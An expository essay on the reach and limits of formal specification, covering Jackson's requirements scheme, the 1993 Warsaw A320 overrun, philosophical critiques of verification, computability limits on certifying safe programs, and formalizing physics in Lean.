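# How far formal specification reaches beyond mathematics into physics, biology and law

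## What a formal specification is and where it meets the world

A formal specification states what a system must or must not do, in a language with exact rules of meaning. Engineers write most requirements in ordinary prose, which can be read in more than one way. A formal specification uses logic or mathematics instead, so a computer can work with it. Its main use is in formal verification, the practice of producing a machine-checkable proof that a model of a system satisfies its specification. Hillel Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, also distinguishes writing precise specifications from proving things correct, whether those things are program code or abstract designs.

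Both practices come from mathematics and computer science, where the objects have exact definitions. People have since tried to extend them to physical theories, living systems, tax law, processors, vehicles and even the notion of harm. How well that works depends a good deal on how the symbols in the formal statement refer to things outside the computer.

### One program property, in words and in logic

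Take a program that receives a list of numbers and returns the largest. A first attempt at a specification in words might be: the result is at least as large as every number in the list. Writing a₁ to aₙ for the list and m for the result, the same sentence in logic is

∀i. aᵢ ≤ m

where ∀i means "for every position i in the list". This statement is exact, and it is wrong. A program that finds the largest number and then adds one to it satisfies the formula. The words left out something any human reader would supply, namely that the result has to be one of the numbers in the list. The repaired version is

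(∀i. aᵢ ≤ m) ∧ (∃i. aᵢ = m)

with ∧ for "and" and ∃i for "there is some position i".

To prove that a program meets this specification, one needs a model of the program that describes what it does at each step under the rules of its programming language. Suppose the program takes the first number as its current best, goes through the rest in order, and replaces the best whenever it finds a larger number. The proof rests on the claim that after k numbers, the current best is at least as large as each of them and equal to one of them. This holds after the first number, because the best is that number. If it holds after k numbers and the next one is larger than the best, that number becomes the new best and is larger than everything before it. If the next one is not larger, the old best stays and is still at least as large as everything so far. The claim therefore holds after k + 1 numbers,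 and at the end of the list it is exactly the specification. The proof also requires the list to contain at least one number, which the program's caller has to guarantee.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, is software that checks such an argument. A person or an AI model writes the specification, the model of the program and the proof in the assistant's language, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of its logic. It would also accept a correct proof of the first, defective formula.

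The list program runs once and stops. A lift controller or a brake computer keeps running, and the order and timing of events matter. Engineers describe these with temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (written □) and "eventually" (written ◇). "The lift never moves with its doors open" becomes □(doors open → car stationary).

### Machine, world and requirement

Everything in the list example happens inside the computer, but lift passengers care about the car and the doors, and the controller is only a means of moving them. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave define a requirement as a desired relationship among phenomena of the environment, which the machine is there to bring about. A specification, in their narrower sense, describes machine behaviour sufficient to achieve the requirement and mentions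 only events and states that the machine and its environment share.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of a lift controller. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where someone pressed the button, but the controller has no direct access to the car's position. It interacts with the world only through a motor switch and a set of sensors in the shaft, and a few physical facts link these to the car's movement. The sensor at a floor is on when the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. To bring the car up to a floor, the controller switches the motor on with its polarity set upwards, waits for the sensor, and switches the motor off. On Jackson's figures, the car stops 0.25 inches below the floor. If wear in the machinery let the car coast for 10 inches, it would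 stop 1.75 inches above the floor, even though every line of the program was still correct.

The general form of the scheme is

W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the domain assumptions, which are the claims about how the world behaves that are assumed in the proof. S is the specification of the machine, and R is the requirement about the world. The symbol ⊢ means that one can derive R from W and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment. (Jackson's 1997 paper uses E, for environment, instead of W.) Jackson borrows two terms from grammar, calling W indicative because it states what is already the case, and R and S optative because they express what somebody wants to make true. If a requirements document mixes the two moods, readers can't tell which sentences the builders must make true and which they are only assuming. The assumptions can also be hard to get right, because W has to describe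 the world as it will be once the machine is running, and a new system may change traffic patterns or people's habits in ways its designers fail to predict.

Jackson restricts S further, so that a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about lift shafts. S should reduce to two kinds of clause. One requires the machine to bring about an event e within a time limit t if a condition c holds, and the other forbids it to let e happen as long as c holds. In temporal logic these are □(c → ◇≤ₜ e) and □(c → ¬e), where ¬ means "not". c may depend only on the history of shared events, and e must be something the machine controls. Some requirements cannot be put in this form. Jackson's example is a rule that the lift should cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The rule is easy to write in logic, but no controller can satisfy it with ordinary lift equipment, because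 buttons and floor sensors do not identify who pressed and who left.

The division is still in use. In *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist*, Wayne (2026) teaches engineers to consider a system's abstract specification, the environment it assumes and the properties it should have. These correspond closely to S, W and R.

### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in heavy rain. Two of the 70 people on board died. The accident has become a standard example of a false domain assumption, though the usual account differs from the official findings.

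The assumption concerned reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft on the runway by directing engine thrust forwards. In flight it can be catastrophic, so the A320 had an interlock to prevent it. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Daniel Jackson, 2009) describes interlock software that blocked reverse thrust unless it received pulses from turning wheels. On the wet runway the aircraft aquaplaned (its tyres slid on a film of water), so the wheels did not turn and the software kept reverse thrust off. Daniel Jackson credits the view of requirements behind the example to Michael Jackson, and notes that the account is simplified.

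The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives a different condition for the reversers, which would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, each under a load of at least 6,300 kg. Wheel speed was not part of that condition, but it was part of the logic for the ground spoilers, the wing panels that destroy lift after landing. The spoilers needed either both shock absorbers in compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

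The crew had heard warnings of wind shear and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, with a tailwind well above the permitted limit. They banked to the right against the crosswind, and the right gear touched down alone, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. About four seconds later they set the reverser levers to full. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked until the left gear made recorded contact at 1,525 metres, nine seconds after the right. The crew could not override the lock-out. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres further on.

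Let G mean "the aircraft is on the ground", C mean "both shock absorbers are compressed", and T mean "reverse thrust is available".

R: T ⇔ G

S: T ⇔ C

W: G ⇔ C

The sign ⇔ means "exactly when". R follows from S and W by substituting one letter for another, and any proof assistant would accept the derivation. *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, reports that the braking software had operated according to its specification, S.

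W combines two claims. The first is that if there is compression on both sides, the aircraft is on the ground. This supports the half of R that forbids reverse thrust in the air, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The second is that if the aircraft is on the ground, there is compression on both sides. This supports the half of R that gives the pilots reverse thrust when they need it, and it was false for nine seconds. A team that verified only that the system prevented the catastrophic case, reverse thrust in flight, would have had a valid proof based on a true assumption, and the aircraft would still have overrun the runway.

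It is also unclear which line was wrong. If "on the ground" means that at least one main wheel is touching, W was false. If it means that both gears are carrying the aircraft's weight, W is true almost by definition, and the fault lies in R, under which a crew with one wheel down and running out of runway cannot use reverse thrust. The Main Commission recommended that the manufacturer look into emergency use of spoilers and reversers regardless of the aircraft's logic, which amounts to changing R.

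The Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and actions, and found that abandoning the landing was justified and still feasible. It listed the braking logic only among the things that affected what the crew could do. Still, the aircraft covered roughly 400 metres between the crew's call for full reverse and the release of the lock, and the Commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. Because the aircraft was already slowing over those 400 metres, we cannot tell from these two figures whether earlier reverse thrust would have saved it.

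### Three separate questions

People who say that a system is "proved safe" may be running together three questions that the scheme keeps apart.

A proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes its statement, which in the Warsaw case means whether R follows from W and S. The check is about as conclusive as anything in engineering, since the remaining doubt concerns bugs in the checking software. The proof assistant cannot check anything else, because it works on symbols and has no access to what they stand for.

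Fidelity is how closely a formal statement matches the intention, legal text or physical behaviour it stands for. The first formula for the largest number lacked fidelity. Jackson's remedy is the designation, an informal rule for recognising in the world whatever a formal term refers to. "Mother(x, y)" is ambiguous until someone writes down that it means the genetic mother, which excludes stepmothers and settles cases of surrogacy. Some everyday words are hard to designate, such as "flight" in an airline's software, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. Jackson suggests building on landings and take-offs, which observers can identify reliably, and defining the rest from them. Carelessness about what a term or signal refers to has had serious consequences. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control-panel light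 was supposed to show whether a certain valve was shut. It actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and the valve was open.

Evidence that a model matches the world has to come from measurement and experience, and it is never complete. Jackson thinks programmers may usually treat the computer as a formal system, because engineers have worked hard to make the hardware behave as the manual describes. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disputed, however, whether one can prove anything about a physical machine. The rest of the environment has not been engineered to match a description. We can be certain whether someone hit a key on a keyboard, but we can be very unsure whether one car hit another. Jackson concludes that a claim about the finished system cannot be more accurate than the fit between its basic terms and the reality they describe,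 however rigorous the reasoning.

So "can be stated", "can be proved" and "is true of the world" are different properties, and a system can have one without the others. The rule about the lift passenger who gets out early can be stated, but no one can prove that an ordinary lift obeys it. The Warsaw requirement was validly derived but was false on the day of the accident. Many bridges stand up even though no one has formally stated what standing up means.

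Software, like physical things, can be hard to specify. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, argues that most software has no precise specification and perhaps cannot have one. Galois spent several years on a formal description of the PDF document format for a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. The format has a well-maintained written standard, but PDF readers also try to open faulty files, and each repairs them a little differently. The resulting specification matched neither what real readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do. Verification has succeeded with systems such as compilers and microkernels (small operating-system cores), which have clear boundaries, simple mathematical descriptions and users who agree on what the system is for. Galois expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, engineers will quickly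 verify systems of this kind and then get stuck on everything else because they lack statements to prove.

How far formal specification can reach is partly an empirical matter, and the available evidence bears unevenly on the three questions. Engineers can use an argument that some property resists definition to predict where they will have trouble, but a single working specification is enough to refute it. A finished piece of work, such as a library of physics in Lean or a tax statute written as a program, shows that the thing can be stated, but not whether the statement is faithful. Controlled experiments give better evidence of fidelity. When several people or AI models translate the same passage of law and their versions disagree, either some versions are wrong or the passage has more than one meaning. Checking whether a model matches the world requires comparing it with the physical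 object, for instance by running the same instructions on a chip and on its formal description, and the result covers only the cases tried. The record of a funded research programme shows what particular people delivered with a particular budget, which helps in judging plans but is weak evidence about what is possible in principle.

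## Arguments that some properties cannot be written down

Since the 1970s, critics of formal methods, including programmers, philosophers, lawyers and logicians, have argued that formulas cannot express everything people want from a system. Several of their arguments concern proofs or physical machines and do not show that a specification cannot be written.

### From an informal wish to a formal text

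De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, aimed mostly at proofs. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they argued, because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. Nobody will do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so the verification cannot earn anyone's trust. They added a shorter argument about specifications:

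1. What people want from a program starts out as an informal requirement.
2. The program is a formal object.
3. Somewhere in between, someone has to step from the informal to the formal, and that step cannot itself be formal.

The conclusion is correct, and it applies to every specification. A formal proof can only relate formal statements to each other, so nobody can prove that a specification matches the informal idea behind it. The specification can still be accurate. The formula for the largest number in a list took two attempts, and any reader can now see that it is right. De Millo and colleagues themselves said they would not reject verification for this reason.

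Their better evidence concerned size and change. The payroll program of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specifications of real systems changed daily or hourly. They also observed that comparing a program with its specification is a useful check only if people derive the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, somebody uses one to revise the other.

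The 1979 paper predicted that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough for a real-world task, but researchers have since verified an operating-system kernel, seL4, and most of a C compiler, CompCert. A reader's comment under Lipton's *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) quotes a report of a test of compilers with randomly generated programs. The testers found faults in every compiler they tried, but after about six processor-years they had found none in the verified part of CompCert. With proof assistants, nobody has to read the long proofs, but people still have to read the statement being proved. Lipton, who has mixed feelings about the 1979 paper, still asks, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Leslie Lamport, who replied at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*, credits the paper with excellent observations but complains that it offered readers a choice between sensible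 engineering with no verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

### Models and physical machines

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a program proved correct can still do something terrible. Designers, he argued, always work from a model that picks out some features of the world and ignores the rest. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification written in the terms of that model. But the running system acts on the world, and Smith argued that no formal theory covers how the model relates to the world. He used the 1960 false alarm at Thule in Greenland as an example. On 5 October, the American early-warning radar there picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported a large Soviet missile attack. Officers doubted the report and no one retaliated.

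An engineer who had thought of the moon could have written a condition to exclude its radar echo, which takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than an echo from any missile within range. In the scheme W, S ⊢ R, the fault was a false sentence in W, roughly "every strong echo comes from something nearby". Smith's argument shows that designers cannot know that they have thought of everything, but it does not identify anything they could not write down once they had thought of it.

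Three years later another philosopher, James Fetzer, started a much louder dispute. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, separated algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make things happen in a machine. Deductive proof suits algorithms. For programs, he wrote, a completely reliable general method "is not even a theoretical possibility". The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reproduces a critic's summary of the argument:

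1. Program verification is meant to give a mathematical guarantee of a program's performance.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which machines cannot execute, but not for programs, which they can.
3. Since no guarantees are available, there is little to gain and much to lose in pursuing them.

Fetzer accepted the summary, as long as step 1 described his opponents' view and not his own. He supported step 2 by arguing that a computer is a causal system, and that we know how causal systems behave only through experience, which never gives certainty.

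Ten researchers denied step 1 in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They wrote that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee, and called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had promised one. Hoare had indeed written that people can in principle find out all the consequences of executing a program from its text, by deduction alone. Other critics of Fetzer gave up that ambition and defended verification as a physical science that makes very accurate predictions. William Bevier and two colleagues argued that if one models the machine down to its logic gates, the gap between model and object becomes too small to matter. They added that denying any relation between a physical AND gate and the logical "and" would mean denying that physics is possible.

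Barwise accepted that there is a gap between a model and the thing it models, but he thought it was rather less of a problem for computers than for bridges or planets, because people build computers and know how they work. He also criticized the verifiers for sometimes confusing the two.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that verification is always impossible. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. But such a specification rules nothing out, and Fetzer's point still holds for any specification that rules something out. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. The seL4 developers still test the parts of the kernel that their proof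 assumes are correct, its timing, and whether its interface is the one they intended.

Fetzer's argument therefore concerns whether a proved statement is true of a particular machine. It puts no limit on which statements people can write.

### Open texture

Another argument is that a specification may depend on words that cannot be defined for every possible case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this in his essay *Verifiability* (1945). People learn a word such as "gold" from familiar cases and may then define it by tests, such as colour, density and chemical behaviour, that settle the cases they had in mind. Waismann asks what we would say of a substance that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. We could not decide from the definition or past usage whether it was gold. We could amend the definition to cover this case,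 but other unforeseen cases would remain possible. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is already vague, and a rule about the number of grains would fix that, whereas a word with open texture could become unclear even if it had never caused trouble before.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in a 1958 article and in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in the park clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot settle every case in advance. They do not know every combination of facts that will arise, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. A council that banned vehicles to keep the park quiet and peaceful has not yet weighed quiet against the pleasure of children in electric toy cars. Lon Fuller,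 replying to Hart in 1958, asked whether the rule would forbid local people from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial.

The rule itself goes into logic at once:

∀x. vehicle(x) → ¬allowed(x)

It is also easy to supply a definition, for instance that a vehicle is anything with wheels and a motor. Every case then has an answer, and the rule allows a horse-drawn coach into the park but keeps out an electric wheelchair and the war memorial. Open texture prevents any guarantee that the formula will agree with the judgement people would reach in a new case, but it does not prevent anyone from writing the formula.

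The argument is also weaker where somebody has the authority to make the definition final. If a statute defines "vehicle" as anything on the vehicle register, the formula only has to match the register. Any objection the wheelchair user has is then to the law rather than to its translation into a formula.

### The frame and qualification problems

Even when every term is defined, a description of actions needs to cover what they change, what they leave unchanged and when they succeed. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered the difficulty of specifying what actions leave unchanged, known as the frame problem, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They were writing axioms for a person who looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. To prove that the plan works, they had to state not only what each action achieves but also that a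 person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Such statements are needed because logic alone does not imply that facts persist. With n actions and m changeable facts, one may need about n × m of these statements, so 100 actions and 200 facts could require 20,000.

For many settings logicians have solved it. Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution uses one axiom per fact. If F is a fact and a is an action, then

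F holds after a ⇔ a makes F true ∨ (F holds before a ∧ a does not make F false)

where ∨ means "or". The 20,000 sentences shrink to 200. But someone has to list, for each fact, all the actions that make it true or false. In a chess program the rules of the game supply the list. In a kitchen, someone has to think of the cat.

McCarthy later called the matching difficulty with preconditions the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowing boat, one needs oars that are unbroken and fit the rowlocks, a boat that does not leak, and so on. Anyone can think of another condition, so no finite list can be recognised as complete. One response is default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies. Someone writing the specification can state that the boat will cross unless something is abnormal, and withdraw the conclusion on learning of a leak. This rule is short and exact,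 but the word "abnormal" covers all the unlisted conditions without identifying them.

Practitioners of formal verification usually write down the conditions they know and prove that the result holds whenever those conditions are met. The proof is valid, but the qualification problem remains, because the domain assumptions may not cover the situation at hand. The interlock at Warsaw relied on such a condition, that both shock absorbers be compressed, and the landing that failed to meet it was unusual but not hard to explain.

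### Rice's theorem

People often cite exact impossibility results from computability theory as limits on specification. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of what a program computes, rather than of the program's text, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can always finish and correctly determine whether an arbitrary program has it.

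The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can determine, for every machine M and input w, whether M ever halts on w. Suppose a program q has the property and a program that runs forever without output lacks it. (If the endless program has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Let r be a program that first simulates M on w and, if the simulation finishes, behaves exactly like q. If M halts on w, r computes what q computes and has the property. If M never halts on w, r runs forever and lacks it. A procedure that could determine whether r has the property in every case would therefore also determine whether M halts on w, which contradicts Turing's result.

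The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but each program that anyone cares about could still have a proof. The program that finds the largest number in a list has a proof a few lines long, because it makes one pass through a finite list and a simple claim holds after each step. Engineers who intend to verify a system have no reason to ship r. They choose programs like the list program and write the code and its proof together.

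The theorem does not apply to a checker that may also answer "don't know". *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows what such a checker still cannot do. In the simplest version, the checker always finishes and never gives a wrong answer. The paper constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the verdict is "this halts", and otherwise stops. A checker that is never wrong cannot give that verdict, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines, but the checker itself cannot confirm it. The limitation is real, though the program that demonstrates it was built for that purpose.

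### A finite rulebook for safe programs

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, turns from verdicts to evidence. An AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for what is allowed and another for what is forbidden. Both may be of any finite length, and the gatekeeper may read the code and take unlimited time. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

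- The programs are in a language that can express any computation, with no bound on time or memory.
- The rule judges a program only by what it visibly does.
- Every entry in a rulebook comes with a finite certificate that a machine can check.

For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", a rulebook can cover exactly the unsafe programs, because the number of the step at which a program breaks the rule certifies that it is unsafe. No rulebook can cover exactly the safe programs. The proof uses a program that simulates a Turing machine M on input w and performs the forbidden operation only if the simulation finishes. This program is safe exactly when M never halts on w, and no system of certificates can cover exactly those cases. For two other rules, that output must not depend on a secret and that every request must eventually get an answer, no rulebook can cover exactly the programs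 that follow the rule or exactly the programs that break it.

For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Because the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation. The program is about as long as the rulebook.

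All of this limits checking. The rule is easy to state. With B(p, t) for "program p performs the forbidden operation within t steps", it reads

∀t. ¬B(p, t)

and the paper is explicit that each of its three rules has a short, exact description. It is equally explicit that the forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm. Systems already in use avoid the theorem by giving up one of the things it demands.

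| Mechanism | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating-system kernel | Admitting every safe program |
| Ethereum's gas budget, which caps the computation in each transaction | Unlimited running time |
| Runtime monitor, which stops the forbidden operation when a program attempts it | Judging the program before it runs |
| Proof-carrying code, in which each program arrives with a checkable proof | Admitting safe programs that come without a proof |

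Even with a time limit, any checker that is always right must do about as much work on some programs as running them to the limit, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Ordinary programs rarely require this much work. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. However, random programs are a poor guide to what a hostile author would submit, since such an author could use the self-referential construction described above.

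The result also gives some help to people who write rules. Evidence can confirm that a program has complied with a rule like "Record an entry in the log before changing any file", because once the program has visibly satisfied the rule, nothing it does later undoes that.

### Young's argument about harm

In *What is Harm?*, Robin Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that harm cannot be completely specified for any system where harm is defined outside the specification. Let O be whether an outcome is really harmful, and let V be the specification's verdict on it. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about O before seeing the verdict. The mutual information I(O; V) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young claims that H(O) always exceeds I(O; V), so some uncertainty about harm always remains.

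The standard identity is

I(O; V) = H(O) − H(O | V)

where H(O | V) is the uncertainty left once the verdict is known. It cannot be negative, so mutual information never exceeds entropy. The two are equal when H(O | V) = 0, which happens whenever the verdict settles the matter. Suppose half of all outcomes are harmful, so that H(O) = 1 bit. If the specification is always right, I(O; V) is also 1 bit and there is no gap. If it is wrong one time in ten, on harmful and harmless outcomes alike, H(O | V) is about 0.47 bits and the mutual information is about 0.53.

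Information theory thus allows a gap but does not require one. Young's proof bases the strict inequality on the premise that harm is external to the specification, but that premise does not imply it. The customer's idea of the largest number in a list is also external to the formula, yet the repaired formula agrees with it for every list. The impossibility follows only if one assumes that no specification can match harm in every case, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

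Mutual information is also an awkward measure of fidelity, because a specification that swapped the labels "harmful" and "harmless" on every outcome would still have the full 1 bit.

If there are infinitely many possible cases, one can prove that some ways of dividing them into harmful and harmless have no finite description in any given language, because there are more such divisions than finite texts. The proof does not settle whether the human concept of harm is one of these divisions, because that is a question about people. Several researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm, which can be tested against cases.

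Young (2025) calls harm an "external, ambiguous concept" in a later abstract, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*. Ambiguity supports the conclusion better, but it undermines the calculation. If some outcomes are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, O has no value for them, and H(O) is undefined until somebody decides how to count them. The remaining argument is close to Waismann's point about gold and is limited in the same way, since people can still write an exact definition of harm, though they cannot be sure it will fit cases they have yet to meet.

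### Dodds's five marks and the PDF format

Mike Dodds of Galois, arguing from practice, distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Verifying all of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it because they have verified a smaller compiler. Nobody knows how to start verifying a web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is supposed to do.

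Dodds offers a rule of thumb that the most useful specifications tend to share five features. They use fairly simple mathematics. People or tools can reason using the specification instead of the system itself. The system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there. The system's designers and users agree that it should behave as specified. Finally, the specification changes little when the system changes. Agreement and stability are facts about the people around a system, which may be why logicians' arguments rarely mention them.

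In DARPA's SafeDocs project, Galois could not reduce the PDF format to an agreed specification, although the format seems like something that could be specified. Galois had help from the PDF Association, which maintains the written standard, and used DaeDaLus, a language it had built for the purpose. In a large collection of files, the team could identify some that followed the standard closely and others that were deliberately malformed to exploit a weakness, but it could not classify most of them as good or bad. The cause is as much commercial as technical. Users blame the PDF reader when a file fails to open, so its developers have a reason to repair faulty files instead of rejecting them.

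The PDF case supports a slightly weaker claim than Dodds's view that most software cannot be specified precisely. The source code of any one PDF reader already describes exactly what that reader does with every file, but there is no agreement about which reader is right, and better notation would not create it. His account of client meetings supports the same claim, since clients who are asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour often reply that they have never thought about it.

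Much of what matters for safety needs less than a complete specification. The compiler for the Rust programming language prevents certain memory errors in programs written in the safe part of the language, so a PDF reader written that way avoids them however the PDF format is defined. Pavel Panchekha similarly argues that engineers can often formalise the lower-level parts of a system even if its highest-level goals, such as being attractive, are hard to formalise. One of his examples is a University of Washington project to verify the software that controls a neutron therapy machine. Dodds notes in a footnote that even compilers and microkernels are easy to specify only with today's tools, which took half a century to develop.

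## Physical theories in proof assistants

Physicists already write their theories as equations, which makes physics an obvious place to try formal specification outside mathematics. The idea dates back at least to 1900, when the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of open problems. In the sixth, he asked for axioms for the parts of physics in which mathematics plays an important role, starting with probability and mechanics. His model was geometry, where a few stated assumptions imply all the theorems. He also asked for a mathematical account of how the laws of motion for continuous matter, such as air or water, arise from the behaviour of atoms.

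### Axioms for particles

J. C. C. McKinsey, A. C. Sugar and Patrick Suppes answered part of the request in *Axiomatic Foundations of Classical Particle Mechanics* (1953). Their systems have five ingredients: a set P of particles, an interval T of times, a mass m(p) for each particle, a position s(p, t) for each particle at each time, and a list of forces f(p, t, i) acting on it, numbered by i. The axioms require P to be finite and not empty, masses to be positive, positions to have a well-defined acceleration, and the forces on a particle to have a finite sum. The last axiom is Newton's second law:

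m(p) · d²s(p, t)/dt² = Σᵢ f(p, t, i)

The axioms are exact, but they allow almost any motion. If the particles follow any smooth paths, and we define the force on each one as its mass times its acceleration, every axiom holds. To predict anything, a physicist has to add a force law, such as the law of gravity, and the evidence for force laws comes from measurement.

Clifford Truesdell, who had communicated the paper to the journal, attached a note disagreeing completely with its view of mechanics. He wanted axioms for mechanics as a whole and considered particles an insignificant special case.

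### Libraries of physics

Current work formalizes particular areas of physics rather than trying to derive all of it from one set of axioms. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes Physlib, a shared Lean library that combines two earlier projects, PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo. Physlib covers basic electromagnetism and parts of quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information. It builds on Mathlib, the main Lean library of mathematics, which had 289,120 theorems in September 2026.

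A contributor to Physlib can start from the equations used in a particular calculation and prove what follows from them. Someone else may later derive those equations from a more basic theory, which connects the calculation to that theory. Contributors normally state physical assumptions as conditions of a theorem. Lean also lets users declare new axioms, but Krippendorf and colleagues discourage this because two incompatible axioms would undermine every later result.

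Krippendorf and colleagues' introductory example is a particle that consists of a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. Its kinetic energy is ½mv². Lean confirms that this is never negative, since m is positive and v² cannot be negative. Physicists must judge whether the definition suits a given physical object. It omits charge and spin, for instance, and would be wrong for anything moving close to the speed of light. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest two ways to gain confidence in a definition. Someone other than its author can review it, or people can prove many of the results they expect from it, since a wrong definition is unlikely to yield all of them.

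Other groups have worked on smaller areas. Mike Stannett and István Németi (2014) used Isabelle to check a proof that no unaccelerated observer can travel faster than light. Their main axioms are that every such observer finds light moving at the same speed in all directions, that all observers see the same events, and that each observer regards itself as at rest. This speed limit follows from the axioms only if space has more than one dimension. In one dimension, swapping the roles of space and time leaves the paths of light unchanged, so the axioms permit observers who move faster than light.

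In *Formalizing dimensional analysis using the Lean theorem prover* (2025), Maxwell Bobbin and colleagues treat a physical dimension as a list of exponents. Energy, for example, has exponent 1 for mass, 2 for length and −2 for time. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and only quantities with the same exponents can be added. Lean can therefore reject a formula that adds a length to a time, but it would accept one that mistakenly uses a diameter in place of a radius.

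### Wick's theorem

One of the more detailed pieces of PhysLean is a proof of Wick's theorem, which physicists have used since 1950 to calculate what happens when particles collide. Such calculations need the average values, in empty space, of products of field operators arranged in order of time. Each operator has a part that creates a particle and a part that annihilates one. In a "normal-ordered" product the annihilating parts stand on the right, and the average in empty space is zero. Wick's theorem rewrites time-ordered products in terms of normal-ordered ones. For two fields φ and ψ it reads

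T(φψ) = N(φψ) + C(φ, ψ)

where T stands for time order, N for normal order, and C for a correction called the contraction.

In the PhysLean code that *PhysProver* (2026) reproduces, the contraction C is defined as T(φψ) − N(φψ), so the equation for two fields holds by definition. The useful result is a separate lemma that gives a formula for C. If φ is at the same time as ψ or later, C is the commutator of φ's annihilating part with ψ, which is their product in that order minus their product in the reverse order. If φ is earlier, the two fields swap roles. For two fermions, a class of particles that includes electrons, the formula uses a sum instead of a difference, and the swap introduces a minus sign. Another lemma shows that the contraction of a fermion with a boson, the other class of particles, is zero.

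With more fields, the theorem adds up every way of contracting some of them in pairs. Four fields have one arrangement with no pairs, six with one pair and three with two pairs, which makes ten terms. In empty space only the terms in which every field has a partner survive:

C(1,2)·C(3,4) + C(1,3)·C(2,4) + C(1,4)·C(2,3)

With fermions, some of these terms carry a minus sign. Ten fields give 945 surviving terms. The usual proof adds one field at a time. If the new field has the latest time, it goes on the left, and its annihilating part has to move to the right past all the others. Moving it past each operator produces one contraction.

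*Digitalizing Wick's theorem* (2025) covers the theorem for products in a fixed order, time-ordered products, and time-ordered products of fields in normal order. All three forms were already accepted, and the aim was to give others a foundation for formalizing perturbative quantum field theory, in which physicists calculate the effects of forces as a series of corrections.

### The free quantum field

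Whereas Wick's theorem is a rule for calculating within a theory, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) constructs a whole theory in Lean, the free bosonic field in four dimensions. It proves that this theory satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a standard list of requirements. The construction uses Euclidean spacetime, where time behaves like a fourth direction of space and the field becomes a random quantity with a bell-curve distribution. One axiom requires that shifting or rotating this space leave the theory unchanged. Another, reflection positivity, allows physicists to return to ordinary time without getting negative probabilities.

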